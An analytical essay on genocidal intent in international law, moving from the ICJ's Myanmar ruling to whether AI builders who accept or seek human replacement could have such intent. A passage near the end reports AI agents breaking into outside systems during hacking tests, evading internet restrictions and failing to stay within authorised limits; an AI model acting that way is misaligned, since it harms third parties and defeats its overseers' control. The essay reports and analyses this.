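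Judge Joan Donoghue disagreed with the Court's wording in that case. She thought that deaths from an attack aimed only at military targets could still be intentional killings, and that the laws of war mattered more as evidence of genocidal intent. On this view, an air force that bombs a weapons factory, certain that the blast will kill the family next door, kills the family intentionally even if the attack is lawful. It does not commit genocide, because it does not aim to destroy the family's ethnic group. Haque thinks this approach has "the virtue of simplicity".

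In 2026 the Court took a position close to hers. Milanovic explains that, under the judgment, a killing can count as an underlying act even if it complies with the laws of war, though compliance can still be relevant to what the attackers intended. This had little effect on the result because most of the victims were already in the army's power when soldiers killed them, and no rule of war could have justified those killings. The ruling was still notable because, as Haque reports, Myanmar had argued for the opposite view and The Gambia did not dispute it.

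Kamm's lazy soldiers bomb a legitimate target for a genocidal reason. The ruling makes it harder to argue before the ICJ that they are innocent because a lawful killing in war is not murder. If the bombing is an intentional killing and the soldiers want to destroy the group, both elements of genocide seem to be present. Anyone who thinks the soldiers do nothing wrong would have a stronger reason to support Kamm's proposal to revise the Convention.

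Under the Court's statement about killing, the exterminator and the clearer kill intentionally because they want people to die. The regretful builder does too, because he is certain that people will die, which is more than the Court requires. A builder who thought there was a 70% chance that the villagers would drown would probably also kill intentionally, though he might not meet the ICC's standard of virtual certainty. The gambler's 25% chance does not make the deaths "likely" in the ordinary sense, but Haque's broader standard might cover him if taking that risk showed extreme indifference to the villagers' lives.

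None of this gives the regretful builder or the gambler special intent. The International Law Commission likewise distinguished awareness from intent in 1996, in a passage that Haque quotes and the ICJ relied on in 2007. It said that general awareness of the probable consequences for "the immediate victim or victims" is not enough for genocide. The crime also requires "a specific intent with respect to the overall consequences".

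A supporter of the knowledge-based reading could point out that this passage does not quite exclude the regretful builder, who knows both what will happen to each villager and that a whole people will cease to exist. The Commission found the first kind of knowledge insufficient and did not expressly discuss the second. Still, it asked for something "specific" beyond awareness, which more naturally refers to an aim than to a wider kind of knowledge.

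### The states that asked the Court to go further

Eleven states intervened in the case to argue how the Convention should be interpreted. Verfassungsblog notes that several of their declarations focused on genocidal intent. In November 2023, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom filed a joint declaration. They accepted the test for inferring intent but warned the judges not to set the threshold so high that a finding of genocide became nearly impossible. Free Press Journal's *The International Court Of Justice’s Verdict On The Rohingya Genocide* reports their view that courts deciding on intent should consider gender-based violence, displacement and the treatment of children.

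The Court considered all three of those matters when it inferred Myanmar's intent. It also adopted something like the balance the six states wanted, by keeping the strict wording of the test and applying it to the evidence as a whole. However, the states' arguments mainly concerned how to prove special intent. They would help a claimant expose a general who hides his purpose, but the claimant would still have to show that he had one.

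Ireland's intervention is more relevant to the regretful builder. Ireland filed its declaration on 20 December 2024, and the Court admitted it in July 2025, according to *ICJ*, a page published by the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM). Ireland asked the judges to take account of destruction that a perpetrator foresees, even if it is not his purpose. If the Court had accepted this, being certain that a group would be destroyed could have been enough for genocide, at least when a state was responsible.

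The Court does not appear to have accepted foresight in place of purpose. Milanovic examined the judgment for changes in how the Court defines or proves genocidal intent, counting only departures that could affect the outcome of a case. Accepting foresight would plainly be one. He concludes that the Court interpreted the definition as before, apart from "a bit of interpretative loosening", and that its discussion from paragraph 284 onwards mostly restates orthodox positions. The one clear departure he identifies concerns the duty to prevent genocide, which has always depended on what a state knew or should have known.

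Claus Kress was one of the two ad hoc judges, whom the parties choose for a single case. As a scholar, he has proposed that a mental state short of purpose should be enough for low-level perpetrators, provided there is a genocidal attack. The Gambia's case was about whether there had been such an attack.

On these facts, the judges did not have to choose between purpose and knowledge. Myanmar's defence was that it had been fighting rebels, not that it knew the Rohingya would perish and regretted this. The majority answered that when soldiers execute men, attack babies and pursue families on the road, the harm is not a side effect of something else. Having found that the soldiers meant to destroy the group, the Court did not need to decide how it would treat an army that only foresaw the destruction.

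The judgment therefore supports the purpose-based reading mainly by leaving it in place. A reasoned decision about a government that knew a people would disappear but did not want them to would be stronger authority. The judgment is still significant because a state had asked the Court to look beyond purpose, and the Court found genocide without changing the definition.

### South Africa v. Israel

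This may matter next in the case South Africa filed on 29 December 2023, which claims that Israel has violated the Genocide Convention in Gaza. JNS's *World Court rules Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya* reports that Israel denies committing genocide and said in a March 2026 filing that its campaign targeted Hamas and other armed groups after the attack of 7 October 2023. The Court has ordered provisional measures, which are temporary orders to protect rights while a case is pending, but has not ruled on whether Israel committed genocide.

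The judgment against Myanmar means that neither South Africa nor Israel can settle the question of genocidal intent just by proving a military aim. If the judges conclude that Israel wanted to defeat Hamas, they will still have to decide whether the evidence also shows an intent to destroy the Palestinians of Gaza as a group, or a substantial part of that group. South Africa will have to rule out every reasonable explanation that does not include such an intent.

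Milanovic points out that most of the deaths in Gaza occurred during hostilities, whereas Myanmar's soldiers mostly killed people who were already in their power. Soldiers who execute prisoners obviously want them dead. But an army that bombs a building where it believes there are fighters may know that civilians will die and not want their deaths, or it may want them and use the fighters as a pretext. In South Africa's case against Israel, the judges may therefore have to say more about foreseen deaths than they did in Myanmar's case, though they could again consider only whether the evidence proves a purpose. South Africa's written reply is due on 22 November 2027 and Israel's response on 22 May 2029, so a judgment is unlikely before then.

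## What AI builders and advocates have said about human replacement

A few prominent AI researchers and advocates have said publicly that AI should replace humanity, or that they would not mind if it did. Most of them imagine this happening gradually or with people's consent, and none of the statements below describes a plan to kill anyone. The heads of the largest AI laboratories, by contrast, say that AI might wipe out humanity and that they do not want this, but they keep building it. Hardly anyone takes the position of the regretful builder, who is certain that AI will destroy humanity, thinks this is a pity, and builds it anyway.

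### Five attitudes to human disappearance

Someone who works on AI could have any of these attitudes:

- He wants humans gone, like the exterminator who builds a dam to drown the villagers.
- He wants something else and means to remove humans to get it, like the clearer.
- He is certain that his work will make humans disappear, and he does not want that, like the regretful builder.
- He thinks his work might make humans disappear and accepts the risk, like the gambler.
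- He would welcome a slow, voluntary decline, in which people choose to have fewer children or to become machines and nobody kills them. None of the four dam builders has this attitude.

Real statements are hard to sort this way. "Replacement" can mean that AI systems kill everyone, that humans die out over centuries, that they merge with machines, or only that they lose control of the world. People also predict an outcome without saying whether they want it, or welcome one without saying whether they are trying to bring it about. And the list has no category for someone who is certain that humans will disappear and is happy about it, which is roughly the view one well-known roboticist expressed in writing.

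### Moravec and Sutton on humanity's heirs

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec predicted a "postbiological" future in which cultural change has "swept away" humanity and our "artificial progeny" have taken our place. He did not think of this as oblivion, and according to Truthdig's critical article *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he thought we should welcome the machines, which he called "the children of our minds". In a 1995 interview that Elon University has archived, he imagined robots turning matter into a sphere of cyberspace that expands towards Earth, and said, "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions." Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

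In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec also proposed a gentler transition, in which taxes on companies would pay pensions to people whose jobs robots had taken. The retirement age would gradually fall until everyone was retired from birth. Although this sounds like the slow, voluntary decline, a pension does not protect anyone from the expanding sphere, and he did not suggest asking the pensioners whether they wanted the transition. His writings show that he was certain of human replacement and approved of it more clearly than they show that he wanted people to consent to it.

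Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. He won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, in 2025. He also builds AI himself. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he spends his days programming algorithms and calls philosophy a hobby. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, a four-step argument that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable":

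1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The third step is the weakest, because states that disagree about most things have still banned some weapons, even though disagreement makes it hard to stop a technology. Even if all four steps are right, they show only who will hold power, and people can lose power without dying. Sutton's conclusion also allows for augmented humans, who might be the descendants of people alive today.

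Patel accepted the four steps but not Sutton's advice to feel positive about the result. Sutton had said that people could choose to regard AI systems as their offspring. Patel replied that Nazis were human too, and that we would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over states or nuclear weapons, that the present situation is "pretty bad", and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way. Sutton's answer is a reason to be modest about planning the distant future, but a much weaker reason to be relaxed about the survival of people who are already alive.

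In one talk, according to Truthdig, Sutton said that AI systems might "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist" succession. He was also asked, for an October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay on people with such views, whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes the essay at length. Sutton replied that there was nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. If humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he added, "I think it would be OK."

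He told Patel, however, that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this "a very important point". In a talk in Shanghai in September 2025, he said that both AI and human flourishing could come from "decentralized cooperation", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). His statements are not quite contradictory, because he seems to hope for a voluntary succession in which people do well, and to think that even extinction would be acceptable in an extreme case, which he does not claim will happen. His stated hope fits the fifth attitude, but his answer about extinction goes beyond it, because extinction at the hands of AIs would not be voluntary.

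### Advocates of a successor

Daniel Faggella runs Emerj, a market-research firm, and hosts a podcast about what should come after humanity. He does not build AI, but he argues that its aim should be a "worthy successor". In TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he defines this as an entity with more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and therefore moral value "than all of humanity". Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (May 2026) describes a symposium he organised at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the guests that AI could remain a tool, Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

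Although Faggella seeks replacement as a goal, which resembles the first attitude, a person can want a successor without wanting anyone to die, as parents do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites him as an example of advocates who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, but adds that their position remains open to digital species replacing humanity as we know it. His view is closest to the fifth attitude if people are free to refuse, but the replacement would not be voluntary if the successor would take over whether or not they agreed.

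Michael Druggan, who worked at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, took part in what he called the "worthy successor" movement. TechIssuesToday reports that when another X user wrote, "I would prefer my child to live", he replied, "Selfish tbh". He soon announced that he had lost his job because of his posts about "AI philosophy". His reply shows contempt for a preference most parents have, but we can't tell from two words in an online quarrel whether he wanted the child dead, accepted the death without seeking it, or was only making a point about impartial ethics.

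Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs the chip start-up Extropic, co-founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. In July 2022, under his online pseudonym Beff Jezos, he wrote in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". He added in the next sentence, which Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* quotes, that consciousness will have to move to non-biological substrates to spread to the stars.

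Verdon's position on human replacement is too vague to classify. It could mean that people copy their minds into machines, that AI systems travel to other stars while humans stay at home, or that AI systems take over everywhere. Readers argued about it under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter complained that the post relied on a critic's view of what Verdon believed and pointed to Verdon's own text. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay against such views, says that accelerationists are willing to accept human extinction, but the remark about extinction it quotes is Sutton's. The passage it quotes from Verdon says only that staying "perpetually anchored to the human form" would hold back the growth of intelligence.

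The same essay worries more about utilitarians, who want to maximise the total wellbeing of all sentient beings. If AI systems can be conscious and much happier than humans, utilitarians might prefer a world full of AI systems. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have discussed a compromise in which such "super-beneficiaries" get 99.99% of all resources and humans keep 0.01%. AI Frontiers infers that utilitarians who had to choose would almost certainly choose the machines. That is a prediction, and at least one person who reasons impartially takes a different view. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sees no inherent reason to prefer a future of biological humans but says extinction would still be a moral disaster for everyone alive at the time.

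### De Garis and the war over building superior machines

Hugo de Garis directed the China-Brain Project at Xiamen University until he retired in 2010. In *The Artilect War*, he predicts that humanity will divide bitterly over whether to build "artilects", machines with mental capacities trillions of trillions of times greater than ours. "Cosmists" want to build them and think it is human destiny, while "Terrans" put humans first. According to Singularity Weblog, he expects the Terrans to go to war in the second half of this century because they will not accept the risk of extinction, and he thinks the war could kill billions of people.

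Of the statements here, this forecast comes closest to treating people's removal as a means. A Cosmist who killed Terrans so that the artilects could be built would resemble the clearer, since the Terrans would be in his way. But de Garis was predicting the war, and in his scenario the Terrans start it. He also does not sound eager for all of it. In Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he imagines adding a grain of computing matter to a baby's brain, so that the baby is no longer human, and says, "It's terrifying."

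But he was directing a project to build artificial brains when he published the prediction. If he believed it, he was helping to develop technology he thought might lead to billions of deaths. This is closest to the gambler's attitude, although the risk he described comes mainly from people fighting about the machines.

### Larry Page at second hand

Larry Page co-founded Google and was its chief executive while it became one of the leading AI companies. Both accounts of his views on human replacement come from other people.

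In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark recounts a conversation in which Larry Page, according to extracts on Slashdot, argued that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining digital minds would be wrong. Slashdot dates the conversation to 2017, the year the book came out, but Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* places it at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015.

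Musk gave the other account under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine "so long as artificial intelligence survives". Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports that Musk called the answer insane and that Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI.

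The accounts agree that Page favoured digital minds, but only Musk says that Page approved of extinction. Musk competes with Google, and the story helped his case by explaining why he had helped to found OpenAI as a non-profit. His account may still be true, but the only evidence for the most extreme remark attributed to Page is one interested witness's memory of a conversation about ten years earlier. Even if Musk remembers it correctly, Page was answering a hypothetical question, and saying that extinction would be fine does not mean that one is trying to cause it.

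### Laboratory heads who warn of extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. Some critics thought they were exaggerating. In *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, Paul quotes the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who called the statement "just a form of bluffing". If he was right, the signatories believed in the danger less than they claimed, so the statement would be poor evidence that they were knowingly taking a risk.

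In 2023, *The New York Times* reported that Amodei put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 25%. The top of that range matches the figure in the gambler's engineering report, but a catastrophe need not kill everyone, so his estimate for extinction could be lower. On 28 April 2026, Musk told a jury in Oakland that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune, 2026). He also spoke of "extreme concerns" and predicted that AI could be smarter than any human by the following year (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). In September 2026, Altman and Amodei warned the United Nations Security Council about the dangers of AI, the Associated Press reported.

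These statements fit the fourth attitude. The speakers think AI might destroy humanity, say they do not want it to, and continue their work. Faggella told *Wired* that the big laboratories know that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as humans at almost any intellectual task) will probably end humanity, but keep quiet because of their incentives. El Cronista's *El día después de la humanidad* repeats the claim. If true, it would bring the speakers closer to the regretful builder, but Faggella does not run a laboratory, and "probably" still falls short of certainty. The best-known people who consider extinction nearly certain want to stop the work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2023 that building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth.

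The laboratory heads usually justify continuing to develop AI by pointing to their rivals. Musk testified that he wanted OpenAI to be a "counterpoint" to Google. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he argued that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people who want to make money from it, and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

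Stopping achieves little for one company if a less careful rival would build the same system a few months later. But every laboratory can make this argument about the others, and if they all act on it, none of them stops. Amodei seemed to recognise the problem in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for the industry to coordinate how fast it moves. Altman said he agreed.

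Both companies have also slowed down on their own. In July 2026, during a hacking test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026), delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations in similar tests, said in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

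On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

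These decisions delayed the companies' work and probably cost them money, and they were meant to stop AI systems from acting against instructions. Someone who wanted AI to push humans aside would have had little reason to make them. The decisions are weaker evidence of how much risk the companies will accept, since someone willing to gamble on a dangerous project might also pause to fix a known fault and then continue. The pauses followed hacking incidents that had embarrassed the companies, politicians and regulators were already asking questions, and OpenAI started its delayed run within weeks.

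### How common acceptance of replacement is

According to AI Frontiers, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that about 5% of AI professionals think humans should embrace extinction because AI will be fitter to survive. He thinks about 10% are comfortable with extinction because they believe the universe would be better if morally superior AI systems replaced us. If no one holds both views, the two groups make up 15% of the profession. These figures are his impressions, not survey results.

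Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told *The Wall Street Journal* that AI researchers often discuss such ideas at dinners and parties. He thought few people believe them but those few are "positioned in stations of great influence". In *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told guests from the AI industry that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about reproducing biologically, because people could upload their minds instead. The host's remark fits the fifth attitude, but Spinney gives no indication of how many guests agreed.

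Such anecdotes could overstate or understate how common these views are. People who attend a symposium on humanity's successor are more likely than their colleagues to want one, and Faggella's joke to Carson suggests that he knows his guests are unusual. But Druggan's departure from xAI gives other employees a reason to keep similar opinions to themselves.

The large surveys of AI researchers measure how likely they think human extinction is, not whether they would mind it. In 2023, researchers surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic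 Risks* argued that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. Even if the figures are accurate, the question combined extinction with loss of power, and a researcher who answered 5% might be working on safety to lower the risk, might think the benefits of AI justify it, or might not care.

A 2025 survey of AI researchers found a wide range of opinions on the technology. According to Tech Brew (2025), the survey team complained that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out most of these opinions. Moravec, Sutton, Page and the laboratory heads are famous, so their statements are a poor guide to what thousands of less prominent engineers think about human disappearance.

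## Could such builders have genocidal intent?

We assume for the sake of argument that a replacement project would involve one of the underlying acts of genocide and that its victims would belong to protected groups. Both assumptions are disputable, since a builder might deny that he killed the people his AI system killed, and humanity as a whole is not a national, ethnical, racial or religious group.

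Under the courts' interpretation, a builder could have genocidal intent only if he wanted people destroyed, either for its own sake or to get something else. Even then he might not be guilty of genocide, because he would be trying to destroy everyone rather than a particular nation. The judges and scholars whose tests we use were writing about soldiers, officials and governments, so extending the tests to AI laboratories is our own analysis.

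### Five laboratory heads

Suppose the four dam builders and a fifth person now each run an AI laboratory. Each is about to release a powerful AI system.

- The exterminator wants everyone dead and has designed his system to kill them.
- The clearer wants to cover the Earth with computers. People would resist, so his system will kill them first.
- The regretful builder wants a superhuman mind to exist. He is certain that his system will kill everyone, and he wishes it would not.
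- The gambler wants to cure diseases and get rich. He puts the chance that his system will kill everyone at 25%.
- The patient builder hopes that people will gradually choose to have fewer children, or to become machines, until no biological humans are left. He does not want anyone killed or forced.

No court would be left to try a builder who killed everyone. The question of intent matters for people who try and fail, who destroy only part of humanity, or who are still preparing, since the Genocide Convention also punishes attempt and conspiracy.

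The table shows whether each builder would have the intent to destroy a group. It leaves aside the words "as such", which raise a separate doubt about every builder. The last column uses Leo Kuper's foreseeability standard, under which there is intent if the foreseeable consequences of an act "are, or seem likely to be," a group's destruction.

| Builder | Purpose-based reading | Greenawalt | Ambos, for a leader | Kuper |
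|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exterminator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clearer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regretful builder | No | No, unless someone selected the victims by group | No | Yes |
| Gambler | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Patient builder | No, if people can refuse | No | No | Probably not |

Greenawalt wants to convict some people who lack the purpose, without excusing anyone who has it. He even suggests that a commander who picks otherwise lawful bombing targets in order to destroy the group living there should arguably be guilty of genocide. The exterminator and the clearer are therefore guilty on his view too.

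Like the head of government who floods the valley, the regretful builder meets all of Greenawalt's conditions except targeting. But suppose his laboratory builds shelters and admits only citizens of its own country. Everyone else would then die partly because of their nationality. Choosing whom to save is a weaker form of targeting than choosing whom to kill, but the builder knows which groups will die as a result, so Greenawalt could reasonably count it.

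Ambos would acquit the regretful builder because he thinks a leader must have the purpose of destroying the group. He also reports that a purpose, as German lawyers understand it, can include inevitable and closely connected side effects if the person is virtually certain of them. This seems to count against the builder, but the purpose in his example is already to destroy a group, so the passage covers the steps and by-products of a genocide and does not make a different purpose genocidal.

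He also mentions a December 1999 draft of the ICC's Elements of Crimes that referred to an accused who knew that his conduct would destroy the group. The final text kept only the requirement of intent. This change is mild evidence against convicting the regretful builder at the ICC, though states may have removed the phrase about knowledge for reasons unrelated to cases like his.

Under Kuper's definition, whether the gambler had genocidal intent could depend on how his gamble turned out. If everyone survives, the definition does not cover him, because a 25% chance is not "likely". If a whole people dies, a prosecutor could say that the foreseeable consequences of his act "are" the destruction of a group, since he foresaw that it might happen. A definition of intent should not depend on the outcome, because the gambler thought the same things in both cases.

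Destroying a group means doing something to it. The patient builder wants biological humanity to end, which resembles a purpose to destroy it, but he wants people to decide for themselves. According to Greenawalt, the International Law Commission took a similar view of the Convention's clause on preventing births, which it thought required coercion and did not apply to voluntary birth control programmes. The patient builder's intent depends on what he would do if people went on having children. If he would accept that, he only hopes that humanity will end, but if he would put a contraceptive in the water supply, he is much closer to the clearer.

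### A 25% chance of killing everyone

About 8 billion people are alive, so a 25% chance of killing all of them means an expected 2 billion deaths (0.25 × 8 billion). That figure is an average of the two possible outcomes. Either everyone dies or nobody does, and the gambler thinks it three times as likely that nobody will. He therefore cannot know that he is killing 2 billion people, because neither outcome involves 2 billion deaths.

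Another laboratory's product might give each person on Earth an independent 25% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is again 2 billion, but this builder, unlike the gambler, knows that people will die. With so many independent risks, the total will almost certainly be within 200,000 of 2 billion. He also knows that every large nation will lose about a quarter of its members, a bigger share than the fifth of the Muslim community that Bosnian Serb forces killed at Srebrenica. Under a knowledge standard without a targeting condition, he could be guilty of intending to destroy a substantial part of each nation.

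Counting expected deaths as known deaths would give strange results for small risks too. An experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths. A physicist who ran it would count as knowing that he was killing 8,000 people, even though he was almost sure that he was killing nobody.

However, repeated risks can add up to knowledge. Suppose the gambler commits to 20 releases, each with an independent 25% chance of killing everyone. The chance that all 20 are safe is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. He is then practically certain that the series will end in extinction, even though he expects each release to be safe if he gets that far.

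The same calculation applies to 20 laboratories that each take the risk once. Each laboratory head could think that his own system will probably be safe, even if everyone knows that the industry as a whole will almost certainly kill humanity. Vest would convict a person who is practically certain of what a collective campaign will do to a group, but 20 competing laboratories are hardly a collective campaign.

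The gambler may still be a worse person than the dam builder who drowns 4,000 villagers for certain, because the gambler risks every human life for money and cures. But this is recklessness rather than special intent, which does not depend on how bad the act is.

### When replacement means that humans are gone

A builder who says he wants AI to replace humanity may seem to have admitted that he intends humans to disappear. When one thing replaces another, the old thing is no longer there. On this argument, humans' absence is part of what he wants, so he cannot call it a side effect.

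The argument is sound for people who use the word in that sense, but many do not. Electric light replaced candles, yet the people who sold the first bulbs would not have thought they had failed if some households had kept using candles. Kamm's counterfactual test helps show whether a builder wants humans gone. Suppose that AI systems flourish and spread to other stars while 8 billion humans go on living on Earth. The builder wants humans gone if they would regard this outcome as incomplete, but not if they would regard it as a success.

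Wanting humans to be absent is also different from wanting to kill them. Everyone now alive will die within about 120 years, so humanity would end without any killing if nobody had children. To prove an intent to destroy, a prosecutor has to show how the builder meant to achieve his goal. If the builder wants humans gone and releases a system because he knows it will kill them, their deaths are his means. If he expects a peaceful decline and his system unexpectedly kills everyone, he did not intend the killings, even though he wanted the result.

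A builder who wants the Earth's resources for machines is harder to classify. If his machines kill farmers to stop them defending their land, he is like the clearer. If the machines just take the land and the farmers starve, their starving doesn't help him, and he would be just as satisfied if they found food elsewhere. On the purpose-based reading, he is then like the man who floods the valley. This result is uncomfortable because the farmers lose the same land and die either way.

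The builder's defence weakens as his plans grow. If he wants the machines to have all the food, water and air on Earth, people have nowhere else to go, and he cannot get what he wants while they survive. A court could then fairly treat their deaths as part of his aim.

Such a builder might also be charged with inflicting conditions of life "calculated" to destroy a group. As *Myanmar Genocide Ruling Challenges Israel's Defence of Its War in Gaza* (2026) explains, this charge failed against Myanmar because the evidence did not show that the conditions it imposed could, over time, kill a substantial part of the group. Taking all the farmland plainly could, so the dispute would be about whether the builder had calculated the conditions to kill people or only knew that they would.

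### If the machines prove worthy

Some people would accept replacement only on a condition, for instance that the machines prove worthy of taking over, but a conditional intention is still an intention. A robber who has decided to shoot the guard if she reaches for the alarm already has such an intention, even if she never moves. Similarly, a builder who has decided that humans will die once the machines pass a certain test has made up his mind, although he does not know whether they will pass. This differs from a builder who says he will think again when the machines are ready, because he has not yet decided anything.

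Alicia Gil Gil's standard, as Ambos describes it, requires an "unconditional will" to carry out the remaining killings. This excludes the undecided builder but not necessarily the other builder, because his own decision is final and the condition concerns the machines.

When someone intends a crime only on some condition, the condition has usually been met by the time anyone is hurt. A robber who plans to shoot a guard if the guard reaches for the alarm fires only after that happens, so a court can convict the robber without a theory of conditional intent. AI could be different, because releasing a system may be the last decision its builder makes about it. Suppose he programs the system to judge whether machines are worthy and to kill everyone if they are. His intention will never become unconditional, because he will have nothing further to decide. But he resembles a man who plants a bomb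 that will explode if somebody opens a door. If somebody opens it, the man cannot claim that he did not mean to kill anyone.

The condition may also depend on the victims. A builder might want biological humans gone and not care whether they copy their minds into machines or die. Greenawalt describes persecutors with a similar attitude, who feel threatened by a group's language or culture and do not care whether its members assimilate or die. He considers them a difficult case for the purpose-based reading. The case is easier if they carry out a threat to kill those who refuse. Someone who plans to kill everyone who refuses to become a machine intends those deaths, and if he expects whole nations to refuse, he intends to destroy those nations.

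### Refusing to look and carrying on

If the gambler's safety team offers to find out whether his system will kill everyone and he tells them not to, lawyers would call his refusal wilful blindness. In 1996 the International Law Commission rejected a similar excuse from subordinates who say they did not know the whole genocidal plan. It wrote, in a passage Greenawalt quotes, that the law does not let a person escape responsibility "by ignoring the obvious".

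If the gambler is sure what the test would show and only wants to avoid having it in writing, he already knows, and he is a regretful builder. If he honestly puts the risk at 25%, cancelling the test doesn't change his estimate. A court could treat him as if he knew because he chose not to find out, but that would supply only knowledge, not purpose. On the purpose-based reading, wilful blindness therefore makes little difference to a leader. It matters more for his helpers, who can be guilty because of what they know.

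Suppose the gambler allows the test, learns that the system will certainly kill everyone, and releases it anyway. He has become a regretful builder, but he does not necessarily want anyone to die. The ICTY's appeals judges took the same view of Krstić, who kept letting others use his troops after he learned of the killings.

But carrying on is stronger evidence of purpose in the gambler's case than in the dam builder's. The dam builder can sell electricity after the villagers are dead, whereas the gambler wanted cures and money, which are useless if everyone dies, including him. Greed no longer explains much of what he is doing, so he must have another reason to continue. He may want the AI system to exist for its own sake. He may think a rival will release the same system next week, so his own choice makes no difference. Or he may want humans dead. The first two explanations are reasonable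 enough that carrying on should not convict him by itself.

The result could also change if he becomes certain only after the release. If he can no longer stop the system by then, his knowledge doesn't change what he intended. But if he could switch it off and leaves it running because it is killing people, he has the purpose from then on.

### Every nation at once

The words "as such" might protect even the exterminator from a genocide conviction. Under the Niyitegeka ruling, the perpetrator must attack people because they belong to the group. The exterminator wants every Dane to die, but he kills a Danish woman because she is human and would also have killed her if she had been Chilean.

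The prosecution could rely on the reading that Siam's delegate preferred in 1948, which requires only that the victims be a national or religious group. On that reading, it could be enough that the exterminator sets out to destroy the Danes and knows they are a nation. He does set out to destroy them, since his plan fails if they survive.

It also seems absurd that killing all Danes is genocide while killing all Danes and everyone else is not. This is partly a matter of names, because nobody would think the second killing was less serious. The Convention protects groups from people who single them out, and the "great losses on humanity" in its preamble imply that some people survive to suffer them. A law against destroying humanity would make sense, but the Convention does not contain one.

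The courts' reading probably excludes a builder who thinks only about "humanity" or "biological intelligence". A builder who planned to spare a single country would be easier to convict, because he would have chosen his victims by nationality. So would one who tried out his system on a small people first because he valued them least. An exterminator who blamed nations for wars and wanted to abolish them by killing their members might also have genocidal intent, since he would want to destroy each nation as a nation.

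### The engineer who knows

An engineer at the exterminator's laboratory has learned that he intends genocide. She hopes he will fail, but she keeps improving the system because the work is interesting. If he uses it to destroy a people, she is an accomplice to genocide under the ICTY's rule, even though she hoped he would fail.

Ambos requires foot soldiers only to know of the leaders' purpose. She is more like Eichmann than a foot soldier, because she kills nobody and the laboratory may depend on her, so Ambos would treat her as an accomplice at most. When an AI system does the killing, there may be no human foot soldiers to whom his lower standard applies.

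The ICC might find it harder to convict her. Like Devlin's gun seller, she can say that helping the crime was not her purpose. The Court's common-purpose clause requires only that she know the group's intention. But the clause, as Greenawalt quotes it, refers to "a group of persons acting with a common purpose", so it may not apply if the head of the laboratory is the only person who wants anyone dead.

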